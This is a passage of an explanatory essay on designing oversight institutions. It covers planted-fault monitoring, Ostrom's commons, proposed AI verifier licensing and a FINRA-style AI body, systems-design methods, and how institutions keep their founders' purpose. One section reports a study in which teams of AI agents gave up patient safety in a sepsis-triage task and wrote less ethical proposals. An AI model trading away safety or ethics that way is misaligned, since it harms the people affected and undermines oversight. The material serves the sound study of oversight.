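The arithmetic also assumes that the planted faults are the only ones. If Bob truthfully reports that a waiter stole from the till, he loses his wage, because Ann knows that she took nothing. Rahman's model avoids this because workers who expect a real check behave. In practice, Ann would have to investigate each unexpected report before refusing to pay, so she would be doing some of the work she hired Bob to do.

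Rahman answers part of the regress. If no pattern in a monitor's reports could ever reveal that she had departed from her instructions, her reports must still vary with the workers' behaviour exactly as they would if she had obeyed, so they are just as good at catching the workers. Nobody needs to watch for departures of that kind, and planted faults can deter departures that the reports could reveal.

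Ann could still save herself 20 by denying that she had taken any money. Rahman outlines an arrangement in which the monitor and two workers pay one another and the payments always sum to zero. The person who plants the faults then neither gains nor loses by lying, so nobody has to monitor her. Strulovici points out that she could still take a bribe from a worker. The regress ends with somebody who has no stake in the results. Such a person is easier to find than a perfectly honest one, but may be hard to find in an industry with only a few large companies.

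### Monitors who share the water

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom compared communities that had shared pastures, forests and irrigation water for generations without an outside guard. In most of them, the monitors either used the resource themselves or answered to the people who did.

In some Spanish irrigation systems, farmers took water in turn. The next farmer, waiting at the gate, would notice if the current one ran over his turn, and the current one would notice if the next started early. Watching took little extra effort because both were there anyway, and each had a reason to watch because he would lose water if the other cheated. In the Swiss village of Törbel, nobody was allowed to send more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed over the winter, and the official who fined offenders kept half of the fine. Where users hired guards, they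 could easily dismiss those who slacked.

Hurwicz notes in a footnote that Ostrom, Walker and Gardner disagreed with Thomas Hobbes about whether rules need an external authority to enforce them. In a 1992 paper, they reported on laboratory games in which groups shared a resource. Groups that could talk and chose their own system of fines came close to the best possible result.

These communities met conditions that make the circle of guards unusually strong. Cheating hurt the people best placed to see it, they could see it without special equipment, and they expected to be neighbours for life, so their δ was high. The cases were also small, the largest involving about 15,000 people, and Ostrom found that larger systems lasted by building on small groups that did most of the monitoring. She chose arrangements that had survived, so we can't tell from them how often people try this and fail.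 A circle of users also doesn't protect anyone outside it, so farmers who share a canal fairly may still leave nothing for the village downstream.

### Licensed verifiers for AI

American politicians and AI companies spent much of 2026 arguing over who should check the most advanced AI models, and therefore who should check the checkers. On 9 September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on the subject. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, one creates a voluntary licence for "independent verification organisations", private bodies that assess AI systems. The other requires anyone who audits AI for compliance with state law to register from 2029. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or have interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. The laws don't require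 developers to get an audit, but having one can reduce their legal liability.

Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate, which can create a conflict of interest. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the registration law, acknowledges this gap. Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether the state should set standards for an adequate audit.

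Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored the licensing law, according to Telecompaper's *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks*. Freedman's *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one* argues for using private verifiers nationally. The Supreme Court had just ruled that the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, in a case about a commissioner named Slaughter. Freedman concludes that Congress can still insulate the facts from politics, even though nobody can insulate political decisions from it. Under the proposal, competing private verifiers would measure how dangerous models are, and elected officials would decide what to do about it. The verifiers would report to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, and would lose their accreditation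 if they lost their independence.

Freedman doesn't say who should notice when a verifier has lost its independence. CAISI is the natural candidate, but its leaders answer to the Commerce Secretary, who answers to the president. Freedman hopes to avoid this bottleneck by making verifiers' findings public, so that Congress, the states and ordinary citizens can all act on them. Publication would protect findings from an administration that wanted to ignore them, but it wouldn't show whether the findings were right, especially if each developer hires one verifier and readers have no other report to compare.

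In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Keller Scholl replies that the same design failed in finance. Before 2008, banks bundled loans together and paid government-certified credit rating agencies to rate the bundles. If an agency wouldn't give a bundle the top rating, the bank could take it to a more lenient competitor. An agency would have lost customers at once by being strict, while the penalties for being lenient came roughly a decade later and never threatened its survival.

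Delay can change whether the guard takes a bribe. At a δ of 0.9, losing her post next year costs her 90 in today's terms, but losing it in eleven years costs her only about 31. She would refuse a bribe of 50 in the first case and take it in the second.

Besides being lenient for money, the agencies used models that underestimated how many borrowers in different places would default at the same time. Even a fully independent agency could have made that mistake. But Scholl's main point still holds, because agencies that compete for customers are rewarded for giving them what they want. He adds that buyers of AI may want strict verifiers less than buyers of buildings want strict fire inspectors, since much of the harm from AI could fall on other people.

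One proposed remedy for the rating agencies was to assign them to customers at random. Scholl objects that this would destroy the competition that is supposed to make Freedman's verifiers improve. That objection seems too strong, because verifiers could compete on accuracy instead of for clients, as the auditors in Gujarat did once the researchers assigned them at random and paid them more for accurate readings. But that worked because a second engineer could repeat the measurement. Thomas (2026) notes in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that a government body would have to develop and run its own tests to know whether licensed auditors' results were valid, which duplicates their work. It could instead check just a sample of their results, or plant faults as Ann does, by submitting models with a known hidden flaw. But with so few developers, it would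 be hard to keep such a test secret from a verifier.

### A FINRA for AI

The main alternative to licensed verifiers is a single industry body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that US securities brokers must join and fund. FINRA writes rules for brokers and punishes those who break them, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it.

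Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI version in July in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Industry would mostly fund the body, and the federal government would oversee it. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their most advanced models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown. Within days, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan.

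Such a body is partly a circle of guards, in which members watch one another. Thomas expects it to have perhaps a dozen members, few enough to watch one another closely, and each would want its rivals inspected. Unlike Ostrom's farmers, however, they can't directly see what the others are doing, and they wouldn't bear all of the harm that lax rules might cause. They would also share an interest in keeping the rules lax.

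Self-policing by stock dealers has failed before. In the early 1990s, FINRA's predecessor was supposed to police dealers on the Nasdaq stock market, who were its own members. The dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar but avoided odd eighths for many shares, which kept the gap between their buying and selling prices, and so their profit, at 25 cents or more. Two finance professors exposed the practice in 1994 by studying the published prices. The SEC then required more public members on the boards of such bodies.

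In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026), Thomas proposes a self-regulatory body designed to prevent a repeat. Member companies would elect the industry governors, but independent governors would outnumber them by two or three. Each new independent governor would need majority support from both groups. A government supervisor would have to approve the body's rules, and could write its own if the body failed to act. Companies could appeal a penalty to the board, then to the supervisor, then to a federal court. The president could dismiss the head of the supervising agency but not the governors.

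Nobody is at the top of this arrangement, so anyone trying to corrupt it would have to win over the board, the supervisor and the courts, which is harder than corrupting a single overseer. It protects less well against a mistake they all make, and they might all rely on the same few experts. Someone also has to choose the first independent governors. Thomas suggests that Congress could name them in the statute or set up a committee to select them, so the arrangement would depend on Congress at the start.

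The government agency that supervises an industry body may matter more than the body itself. Ramzanali and Lenhart argue in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (2026) that FINRA, the brokerage industry's body, works only because it rests on nearly a century of securities law and the SEC approves what it does. AI has no comparable supervisor, so they want Congress to create an expert agency. The advocacy group Better Markets, which they quote, doubts that FINRA polices brokers adequately even under SEC oversight.

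The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, draws a different lesson from the same history. In the 1930s the SEC's chairman, William O. Douglas, wanted the government to keep a loaded shotgun "behind the door" and hoped never to use it. But the stock exchanges' self-regulation proved inadequate, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more control. Cato expects the same to happen to an all-purpose AI body, and prefers several specialised ones that audit each other under different federal agencies. These audits could catch a careless evaluator. But the agencies Cato suggests, for cybersecurity and for health, both answer to the president, so the arrangement offers little protection against pressure from the White House.

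Each of these chains eventually reaches elected officials, and through them the voters, whom Hurwicz saw as the highest guardians in a democracy. The chain is long in the securities industry. FINRA oversees brokers, the SEC examines FINRA, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, evaluates those examinations in reports such as *Securities Regulation* (2024). Most voters have probably never heard of FINRA, but their representatives sometimes act for them. In 2024, Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded that FINRA explain its record-low number of enforcement actions, according to her office's *Warren Raises Concerns About Steep Decline in Enforcement* (2024).

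A fall in FINRA's enforcement actions is easy to see, but it could mean either that FINRA had become lax or that brokers were behaving better. To judge an AI verifier, a voter or a senator would need to know how many faults it had missed. Nobody can count those before they cause harm, unless someone has deliberately planted some to test the verifier.

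## How can people design oversight of a system they belong to?

Voters usually leave the design of oversight to officials, managers and engineers, most of whom also belong to the system and so cannot plan from a neutral position. Several methods can help these designers. Some are step-by-step procedures for finding what a plan leaves out or where information is lost or misdirected, and others are advice for people who expect some of their plans to be wrong.

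### Twelve questions about what to leave out

Anyone who describes a problem has already made boundary judgements about which facts and whose interests matter, and these usually serve some people better than others. Werner Ulrich's method for exposing such judgements is called critical systems heuristics. Ulrich and Reynolds (2020), in *Critical Systems Heuristics*, present its 12 questions in four groups. Here they are in simpler words:

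| Source of influence | People | What concerns them | Where it gets difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | 1. Who benefits? | 2. What is the purpose? | 3. What counts as success? |
| Control | 4. Who decides? | 5. What do they control? | 6. What lies outside their control? |
| Knowledge | 7. Who counts as an expert? | 8. What counts as expertise? | 9. What do people treat as a guarantee of success? |
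| Legitimacy | 10. Who speaks for people the system harms but doesn't involve? | 11. How can those people challenge it? | 12. How do people reconcile conflicting worldviews? |

For each question, the designer writes down how things are and how they ought to be. Ulrich and Reynolds find that many groups do better if they start with "ought", because strangers warm to each other as they describe their hopes. Starting there also makes their standards explicit before they judge the present arrangement. The designer then looks for gaps between her two sets of answers and compares both with the answers of people who see the situation differently. Two people who seem to disagree about a fact may simply have drawn different boundaries.

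Anyone asking question 9 in the licensing office would soon look at the model that drafts the reports. Ulrich and Reynolds warn about "false guarantors", which offer an assurance they can't support, and a fluent report by the company's own model could easily be one. On question 6, they argue that some of what a system needs, including expertise, should stay outside the decision-maker's control so that others can hold her to account. If the office's director both picks the experts and rules on the licence, she can avoid hearing an awkward opinion. Question 10 may be the most uncomfortable, because nobody in the office speaks for patients who got a wrong answer from the model.

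People don't need training to challenge an expert's plan with the questions. td-net's *Emancipatory boundary critique*, a guide for researchers, quotes Ulrich's example of a plan for a new farming method. Someone who knows no agronomy can still ask who will have the means and skills to adopt the method, and whether the plan will serve only them.

The questions reveal disagreements but don't resolve them. *Assessing assumptions about boundaries with critical systems heuristics* (Ulrich, 2022) leaves resolving them to democratic decision-making. This is reasonable, but someone has to decide who takes part, which is another boundary judgement.

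The evidence is mostly case studies. In the 1990s, Reynolds used the questions to evaluate three rural planning projects in Botswana. He began by writing down his own ideal, in which expertise would not be "beholden to decision maker", so readers could see his standard and dispute it. But a case study like this can't show whether planners make better decisions when they ask the questions.

### Five functions and an audit channel

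Stafford Beer's viable system model is a way of checking whether an organisation has everything it needs to survive on its own. It builds on Ashby's law of requisite variety, and it has five functions:

1. Operations do the organisation's main work.
2. Coordination stops the operating units from disrupting one another.
3. Present management shares out resources and holds the units to account.
4. Intelligence looks outward and ahead.
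5. Policy settles what the organisation is and what it is for.

Present management also has an audit channel, which Beer called "Three Star" and described in *Diagnosing the System* (1985) as occasional but highly detailed intervention in operations. For example, a hospital's managers might normally see a monthly summary from each ward. An auditor who turns up one night and reads the patients' charts will learn things that the ward's manager left out of the summary, perhaps unintentionally.

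The designer chooses an organisation, identifies who performs each function, and checks whether these people can pass enough information to one another. She then repeats this for the units inside the organisation and the larger system around it, because Beer held that every viable system contains other viable systems and is part of a larger one.

*The Viable System Model* (Beer, 1989) describes how the people in charge of policy tend to get absorbed in current operations when nobody looks outward. They have usually been promoted from managing those operations, and when something goes wrong there, they turn to the problems they understand well and stay with them. An inspectorate whose director spends every week on overdue cases may have this problem, even if she handles the cases well.

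Chile tried Beer's ideas on a national scale. The historian Eden Medina recounts in *Project Cybersyn* how Beer arrived in November 1971 to help Salvador Allende's socialist government manage the industries it was taking over. The plan was for factories to send production figures by telex to a single mainframe computer, where software would flag unusual changes. Officials could then concentrate on the factories that needed help instead of reading long reports based on monthly or yearly data.

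In October 1972, truck owners went on strike to bring the economy to a halt. The government used the telex network to find out which roads were open and to direct fuel and materials where people most needed them. Beer estimated that the network carried 2,000 messages a day, and Medina concludes that it helped the government survive.

This is weak evidence for the five functions, because a telex network might have been just as useful to a government that had never heard of them. The forecasting software and the operations room mattered much less in the strike than the network did. Chile never completely implemented the system, and a military coup ended the project in September 1973 (Medina, 2011, *Cybernetic Revolutionaries*). Fernando Flores, the engineer who had invited Beer, had already concluded that the system couldn't deal with problems such as runaway inflation and a lack of foreign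 credit.

Chile's opposition also saw the system as a form of surveillance. Beer wanted workers to control it and to design the models of their own factories, because they knew the factories best. The dispute is relevant to any audit channel that bypasses managers, because such a channel gives people at the top a much closer view of everyone else's work. Its designer has to settle who may use it and for what. Beer had assumed that Allende, as president, performed the policy function, until Allende told him it belonged to the people.

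Beer wrote that an experienced user of the model can expect to find about six causes of concern in an organisation within a day or so. It would be good to know whether two such users, working separately, find the same six.

### Tracing how control fails

A hospital pharmacy runs out of a drug and sends up the same drug at twice the concentration, correctly labelled. A nurse gives the usual volume, as the ward's instructions require, and the patient gets a double dose even though everyone has followed the rules. Leveson's *STPA Handbook* presents System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that assumes accidents can happen this way, through unsafe interactions between parts that have not failed.

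The MIT engineer John Thomas (2025), in *Developing STPA Scenarios*, sets out its four steps. A designer could apply them to the licensing office as follows:

1. She defines the losses to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them, and the system's boundary. One loss is harm to patients, and one hazard is that hospitals keep using a model that has become unreliable.
2. She draws the control structure, which shows who can constrain whom and what feedback comes back. The office constrains the company through the licence, and the company's reports are the feedback.
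3. She looks for control actions that would be unsafe. The office might fail to suspend the licence, suspend it when hospitals have no substitute, suspend it too late, or restore it too soon.
4. She works out how each of these could happen. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, offers prompts such as "Controller incorrectly believes X because …". Here, officials might wrongly believe that serious failures are rare because the model's draft mentioned them once, in an annex.

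The last step identifies the specific fault behind a vague worry about independence, so that someone can repair it. All feedback about the model passes through the company, and some also passes through the model itself.

Designers who belong to the system need to include unofficial influence in their diagram of its control structure. VTT, a Finnish research institute, describes this structure as a hierarchy in which parts with more power of command sit closer to the top. Basir (2025), in *The Social Responsibility Stack*, similarly treats AI governance as a "supervisory controller" in the top layer of six. But a company also has some control over the office that oversees it if it can withdraw the office's drafting tool, and a diagram of only the official lines of authority leaves out this influence. The designer can add arrows for the tool, the fees and the jobs the company may offer to officials.

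STPA has somewhat better evidence than the methods of Ulrich and Beer. Kim reports in *STPA to Subsea* that Japan's space agency tried STPA on an unmanned spacecraft. STPA found everything a conventional fault-tree analysis had found, as well as design flaws, software errors and hazardous interactions. This at least compares two methods on the same system, but it doesn't show that STPA prevents more accidents, since a longer list of scenarios may include many that would never happen. Engineers also choose the losses and hazards at the start, so they will tend to overlook harms they weren't trained to recognize.

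### Designs that allow for mistakes

Each of these procedures still needs someone to describe the system fairly accurately. Beer had doubts about how far this could go, and *The science of the unknowable* (Pickering, 2004) describes his projects as attempts to build systems that could adapt to surroundings they couldn't fully control. Several other writers gave up the idea of a designer who understands the whole system from outside.

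In 1983 Gunther Teubner proposed "reflexive law", in which a legislature regulates how an organisation makes decisions but leaves the decisions to it. Labour law often does this by giving unions a right to bargain without fixing the wage. Similarly, the licensing office could require the company to investigate every serious failure, hear from the hospital concerned and publish what it changed. The office would then need to know less about how to build a safe model, but it would rely even more on the company to be honest and to judge which failures are serious.

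Some statistical evidence supports laws of this kind. Several US states have required factories to plan how to use or release fewer toxic chemicals, often without requiring them to carry out the plans. The economist Lori Bennear found in 2007 that factories under such laws reduced their reported releases more than factories elsewhere. The difference seemed to last only about six years, perhaps because the first plans had covered the cheap improvements. The factories also reported their own releases, so some of the reduction may have come from changes in reporting.

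In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper recommended piecemeal reform. A piecemeal reformer makes one limited change, compares the result with what she expected, and corrects the change before she makes another. If she changed everything at once, she couldn't tell which change had caused which result. Popper also thought that reformers should fight the most urgent evils instead of pursuing an ideal society, partly because people agree more readily about evils. Popper's approach suits overseers who know their understanding is limited. But some reforms don't work in pieces. When Sweden began driving on the right in 1967, everybody had to switch on the same night.

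David Collingridge, who studied technology policy, described a dilemma of timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions whose mistakes they can discover quickly and correct cheaply.

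Such flexibility costs money. Suppose a hospital can build its records system around one AI model for 100, or pay 110 for a system that works with several. If the model turns out to be unsafe, replacing it costs 60 in the first case and 20 in the second. The flexible system costs 10 more and saves 40 if the hospital has to replace the model, so it is cheaper on average if the chance of replacement is above 25%. A hospital that was sure the chance was only 10% would save money on average by choosing the single-model system. Collingridge's advice is more persuasive when nobody can estimate the chance, or when patients would suffer while the hospital switched models.

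Sileno (2024), in *Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!*, makes a similar recommendation for software that applies legal rules. Programmers can never be sure that they have translated a law correctly or anticipated every case, so Sileno wants them to build in ways for people to appeal decisions and for courts to overrule them. Otherwise, someone may win an appeal against a wrong tax bill and receive the same bill again the next month, because nobody can change the rule in the software.

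Jan-Peter Voß and René Kemp brought several of these ideas together in 2006 under the name "reflexive governance". They wanted governments to draw on many kinds of knowledge, try to anticipate long-term effects, let the people involved revise the goals, and treat policies as experiments. An overseer who follows this advice also has to accept that her own office may need to change.

### Expecting overseers to fail

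Johann Laux, a legal scholar at Oxford, applies a principle of democratic government to the people who oversee AI. Democracies limit officials' power in case some are dishonest, without assuming that all are. Laux calls this "institutionalised distrust". By his principles, overseers of AI should justify their decisions, hold their positions for limited periods, decide in groups, have limited powers, answer to courts and other bodies, and work transparently. In the licensing office, this could mean that three officials decide on a suspension together, publish their reasons and move to other work after a few years.

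In a podcast by the Oxford Internet Institute, Laux also criticised oversight by checklist. A company can hand someone two sheets of instructions about bias and errors, then tick a box saying it has instructed her. Somebody would have to test her afterwards to find out whether the instructions work. Laux admits that testing is slow and costly. But people tend to trust an AI system more when they hear that a human oversees it, so a useless overseer may do more harm than having no overseer at all.

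Public bodies that use AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, also have a problem with the timing of oversight. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, interviewed six officials from six German agencies. The agencies mostly reviewed digital projects in response to triggers such as a new feature or a new kind of data, and did little after approving them. Separate data protection or security units could veto a project. Relations with these units were often adversarial, and some officials cut back their plans before showing them to the reviewers.

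An agent may take too many actions for a separate unit to review each one. Schmitz and colleagues therefore want the departments that use agents to do much of the oversight. They would keep some central supervision because staff who both use an agent and oversee it may come under its influence. Six interviews are too few to show how common these problems are, and all six officials were recruited through a course that one of the researchers ran. Still, officials who had worked in mixed teams of reviewers and developers reported more success, so separating overseers from the people they oversee can have drawbacks.

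*Self-governing systems*, which deals with groups that have no outside overseer at all, draws on earlier work by the engineer Jeremy Pitt and the political scientist Josiah Ober. The eight features it lists are rules on these matters:

1. Who may join, who may be excluded, and what members owe the group.
2. How the group does its work.
3. How members can change the rules while the group is running.
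4. How they combine what they know and turn it into joint action.
5. Whom they trust to record that knowledge reliably.
6. How they detect violations and settle disputes, with a right of appeal.
7. What rights and limits apply to the group's power over its own rules.
8. What form of government it has, and how it deals with outsiders.

A designer can use this as a checklist. The licensing office probably has detailed procedures for inspecting the company, but it may have none for changing its own rules when officials find the rules don't work. The list doesn't fit the office perfectly, though, because the paper assumes that members join by choice and can leave. A licensed company can't leave without giving up its business, and patients may not know they are affected. The paper supports the listed features with argument and examples but doesn't test them.

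It also points out that members find it hard to measure how their own group is doing. Measures of change over time are especially hard to interpret from inside, so many groups notice only short-term effects.

### A safety lead for a team of AI agents

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of organising oversight from within, using AI agents instead of people. They gave the same tasks to a single agent and to a team of nine agents running on the same model. The team had one manager and eight programmers.

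In one task, the agents had to write software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, which was impossible. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27 at $4,000 each. Discharging the other 73 at $500 each would bring the average to at least $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose how much safety to give up.

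Teams generally gave up more than single agents did. For Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower with the team's software than with the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and 5 or less for the others. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or even from tests of the team on a different task.

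The researchers tried several changes to the teams:

| Change | Result on the two software tasks |
|---|---|
| All agents share a group chat | Some help with sepsis for two models, but unreliable |
| Agents review each other's work, with or without a focus on safety | No reliable help |
| Every agent hears that it is responsible for safety | Didn't close the gap on sepsis |
| The manager writes a safety specification for everyone | Modest and inconsistent help |
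| One agent becomes safety lead and may change any file | Helped several models, but unevenly |
| Safety lead and specification together | The most reliable, with one model only partly improved on the news task |

The main problem seems to have been diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their own parts of the program. They were less likely to test the whole program, to notice that it would miss sick patients, and to try to fix this when they did notice. In the sepsis task, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The safety lead helped largely by restoring these behaviours. The specification hardly affected them. It apparently helped by making each agent more cautious in its own part, which may be why the safety lead and the specification worked best together. The same behaviours explained much less of the gap in the news task.

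Srinivasan and colleagues also had agents write consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams wrote less ethical proposals than a single agent did. When the researchers added an ethics lead, who stood outside the chain of command but had authority over the team, the teams wrote more ethical proposals than the single agent.

The study used only Claude models, and another Claude model classified the agents' behaviour and graded the proposals. AI agents also don't have careers or friendships to protect. The results therefore apply to human institutions only by analogy, but the analogy is fairly close in places. At Wells Fargo, for example, it may have been nobody's particular job to look into the 700 complaints that examiners knew about.

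In the experiment, the safety lead ran on the same model as the rest of the team, so it didn't provide an outside view and presumably shared the team's blind spots. But the agents had trouble mostly because they didn't look for problems or act on them, and an insider with clear authority was enough to correct that.

### Delay and staged reflection

Critics of reflective methods say that overseers who keep questioning their own assumptions may never act. Voß and Kemp accepted that there is a tension, because understanding a problem requires more views and more doubt, while acting on it requires ending the discussion. For example, while officials hold a third round of consultation about an unreliable model, hospitals will keep using it.

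One reply is to set a deadline and decide in advance what happens if the discussion isn't over by then. The office could limit the model to low-risk uses until it reaches a decision, and lift the limit if the worry turns out to be unfounded. This protects patients, but the delay then hurts the company and the hospitals that would have benefited, so the office still has to avoid frequent false alarms. Ulrich thinks the best systems thinker is the one who is most open about where she has drawn the boundary, and he never asked designers to consider everything. Stating the boundary may take only an afternoon. Some delay is also worthwhile, and Kim mentions a project that put off deployment for six months to fix problems that an STPA analysis had found.

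A more serious criticism is that powerful participants can control the reflection. In the 2000s, the Dutch government used ideas close to Voß and Kemp's to plan a transition to sustainable energy. The head of Shell's Dutch business chaired the main task force. In a 2008 study of the policy, Florian Kern and Adrian Smith argued that established energy companies had come to dominate it. If the people with the most to lose from new goals run the process, the goals can stay much the same even when everyone is invited to question them.

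Defenders can reply that such companies also influence ordinary policy-making, often with less publicity. A public process at least creates a record of who objected and what answer they got. Anyone can also ask Ulrich's questions in public, such as who benefits from a plan, without relying on the organisers. These replies are fair, but they show only that reflection can help critics who already have some power to make officials listen. A designer can look for signs that a process is staged by checking whether it has ever changed a decision its organisers wanted to keep.

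### Redesigning the licensing office

The licensing office could combine several of these methods. Most of the changes would reduce its dependence on the company in some way:

| Change | Method | Dependence it reduces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals report failures directly to the office | Leveson | Informational | Only the company knows how it trained the model |
| Two officials check original records without notice and report straight to the director | Beer's audit channel | Informational | The company decides what to record |
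| Two officials study other countries, industries and models | Beer's outward-looking function | Formative | Much of what they read comes from AI companies |
| Patients and nurses answer Ulrich's questions alongside officials | Ulrich | Formative | The office chooses whom to invite |
| Hospitals must keep a tested substitute for the model | Collingridge | Causal, because a suspension does less damage | A suspension still costs the office its fees |
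| Officials rotate and decide on suspensions in threes | Laux | Formative and material, because friendships and favours count for less | All three may have worked at the company |
| One official is responsible for acting on serious failures | *Aligning AI Teams* | None | Her own ties to the company |

None of these changes deals with the fees, so the office would still need another source of income to afford a suspension. The office would also still influence the company, probably more than before. If the office publishes its new methods, the company will prepare for them.

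The changes would also take five of the office's 20 officials off routine reviews, with two working as auditors, two looking outward and one responsible for failures. If the office now carries out 200 routine reviews a year and each official does an equal share, it would manage only 150. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much officials were finding in the routine reviews.

Popper would advise starting with one change and predicting its result. Suppose the office asks five hospitals to report failures directly to it for six months, and officials predict that the hospitals' figures will roughly match the company's. If the company reports 12 serious failures at these hospitals and the hospitals report 13, reporting through the company was working better than the critics thought, and the office could spend its effort elsewhere. If the hospitals report 31, officials will have to find out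 whether the company missed the other 19, left them out, or doesn't regard them as serious. The official responsible for acting on them may have spent years at the company, and so may find the last explanation reasonable.

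## Can intentions be built into institutions so that they last?

The officials who redesign the licensing office will eventually leave, and their successors may want other things. The successors could abolish the unannounced checks of the company's records, or keep them in the rule book but phone the company the day before. The original officials can leave behind rules, money and people they trust, but political scientists disagree about how long these keep an institution serving its founders' purposes.

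### Procedures that replace supervision

Much of the case for optimism comes from *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, 1989), which examines how politicians who set up an agency can hold it to their agreement when they have little time to watch it. They can rely on the groups the law was meant to help, who will complain if the agency neglects them. But complaints are useful only if the politicians can then correct the problem, and often they can't.

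Suppose the House of Representatives wants the licensing office to carry out 20 inspections a year, the Senate wants 50 and the president wants 80. They agree on 50, but the office carries out 70. The House and Senate want to return to 50, but the president prefers 70 and vetoes their bill. (This ignores Congress's power to override a veto.) The three could never agree to change any number between 20 and 80, because every change would leave at least one of them less happy. If the office carried out 120 inspections, all three would want fewer, but they needn't go back to 50. The president would accept any number between 40 and 120, since 40 is as far from 80 as 120 is. The new agreement could be anywhere from 40 to 80.

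McCubbins and colleagues conclude that founders should constrain an agency before it acts. If the agency has to announce its plans, invite comments and publish its reasons, the founders' supporters have time to object before a new policy acquires supporters of its own. The founders can also choose which side bears the burden of proof. In the United States, a company had to prove that a drug was safe before selling it, whereas the regulator had to prove that a chemical was dangerous before banning it, which gave chemical companies a stronger position. The founders can also give the groups they favour a permanent role in the agency's decisions. The agency then runs on "autopilot", changing its policies when those groups want something different.

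McCubbins and colleagues' main example is air pollution. Congress passed a law in 1970, and the courts then required the Environmental Protection Agency to stop clean air from getting significantly worse. They say Congress hadn't expected this and could no longer restore its original agreement. In 1977 Congress made the agency's procedures more demanding, partly to prevent further surprises.

This shows that politicians care about procedures, but not that the procedures work. In a survey of US state administrators, Woods found that where agencies had to analyse the costs, risks or economic effects of their rules, administrators thought elected officials had less influence over those rules. The theory predicts the opposite, although the survey measured only impressions, and states may have required such analyses where politicians already had little influence.

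Autopilot also preserves less than it seems to, because it keeps an agency loyal to certain groups rather than to a purpose. If patients' organisations have a guaranteed say in the licensing office and later come to depend on grants from the company, the office may start to favour the company too.

### Tied to the mast

The philosopher Jon Elster described a more general way to protect an intention in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens without steering onto the rocks, so he told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore any later order to release him. People also bind themselves when they expect to be tempted, for instance by locking away their savings for five years. A constitution seemed to bind a whole country in the same way.

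By the time he wrote *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster doubted the comparison between a country adopting a constitution and Ulysses having himself tied to the mast. He had come to think that the framers of constitutions mostly try to bind other people, such as their opponents and later generations. A country also has nobody outside it to enforce its constitution, as the crew did in keeping Ulysses tied up.

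Even apparent self-denial may have this motive. In 1791, the assembly writing France's first constitution barred its own members from sitting in the next legislature. Robespierre, who proposed the rule, presented it as a sacrifice. But it also removed the moderates who led the assembly, which suited both radicals like Robespierre and royalists who wanted the new constitution to fail.

Ulysses chose to be tied to the mast, and he would thank his crew once the ship had passed the island. But an official who joins the licensing office in 30 years never agreed to its founders' rules, and she may have a good argument, as well as a motive, for changing them.

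### Designs in other people's hands

Both accounts are most convincing when founders know what they want and look far ahead. Pierson (2000), in *The Limits of Design*, warns against assuming that an institution exists because someone designed it to do what it now does. Designers may choose an arrangement because it seems proper, whether or not it will work. Politicians facing an election may care little about effects 20 years away, and may be unable to predict them. Politics has no equivalent of profit and loss to show that a design has failed.

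*The Path to European Integration* (Pierson, 1994) argues that governments lost some control over the European institutions they founded, partly because they focused on short-term concerns. For example, the Treaty of Rome of 1957 required equal pay for men and women. France wanted this largely because it already had such a rule and feared competition from countries where employers could pay women less. The European Court of Justice later let women rely on the clause directly in national courts, and it became a foundation for much broader law on sex equality.

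An institution can also last without working well. Pierson notes that a replacement is expensive to set up, that people have learned to use the existing institution, and that other institutions have come to depend on it. An institution's age is therefore poor evidence that it still serves its founders' purpose.

That purpose may not have been the official one either. Faguet (2025), in *Complexity in Institutional Reform*, argues that politicians with short time horizons reform institutions, even though the results are so unpredictable, because they often have private goals, which may conflict with the reform's stated aims.

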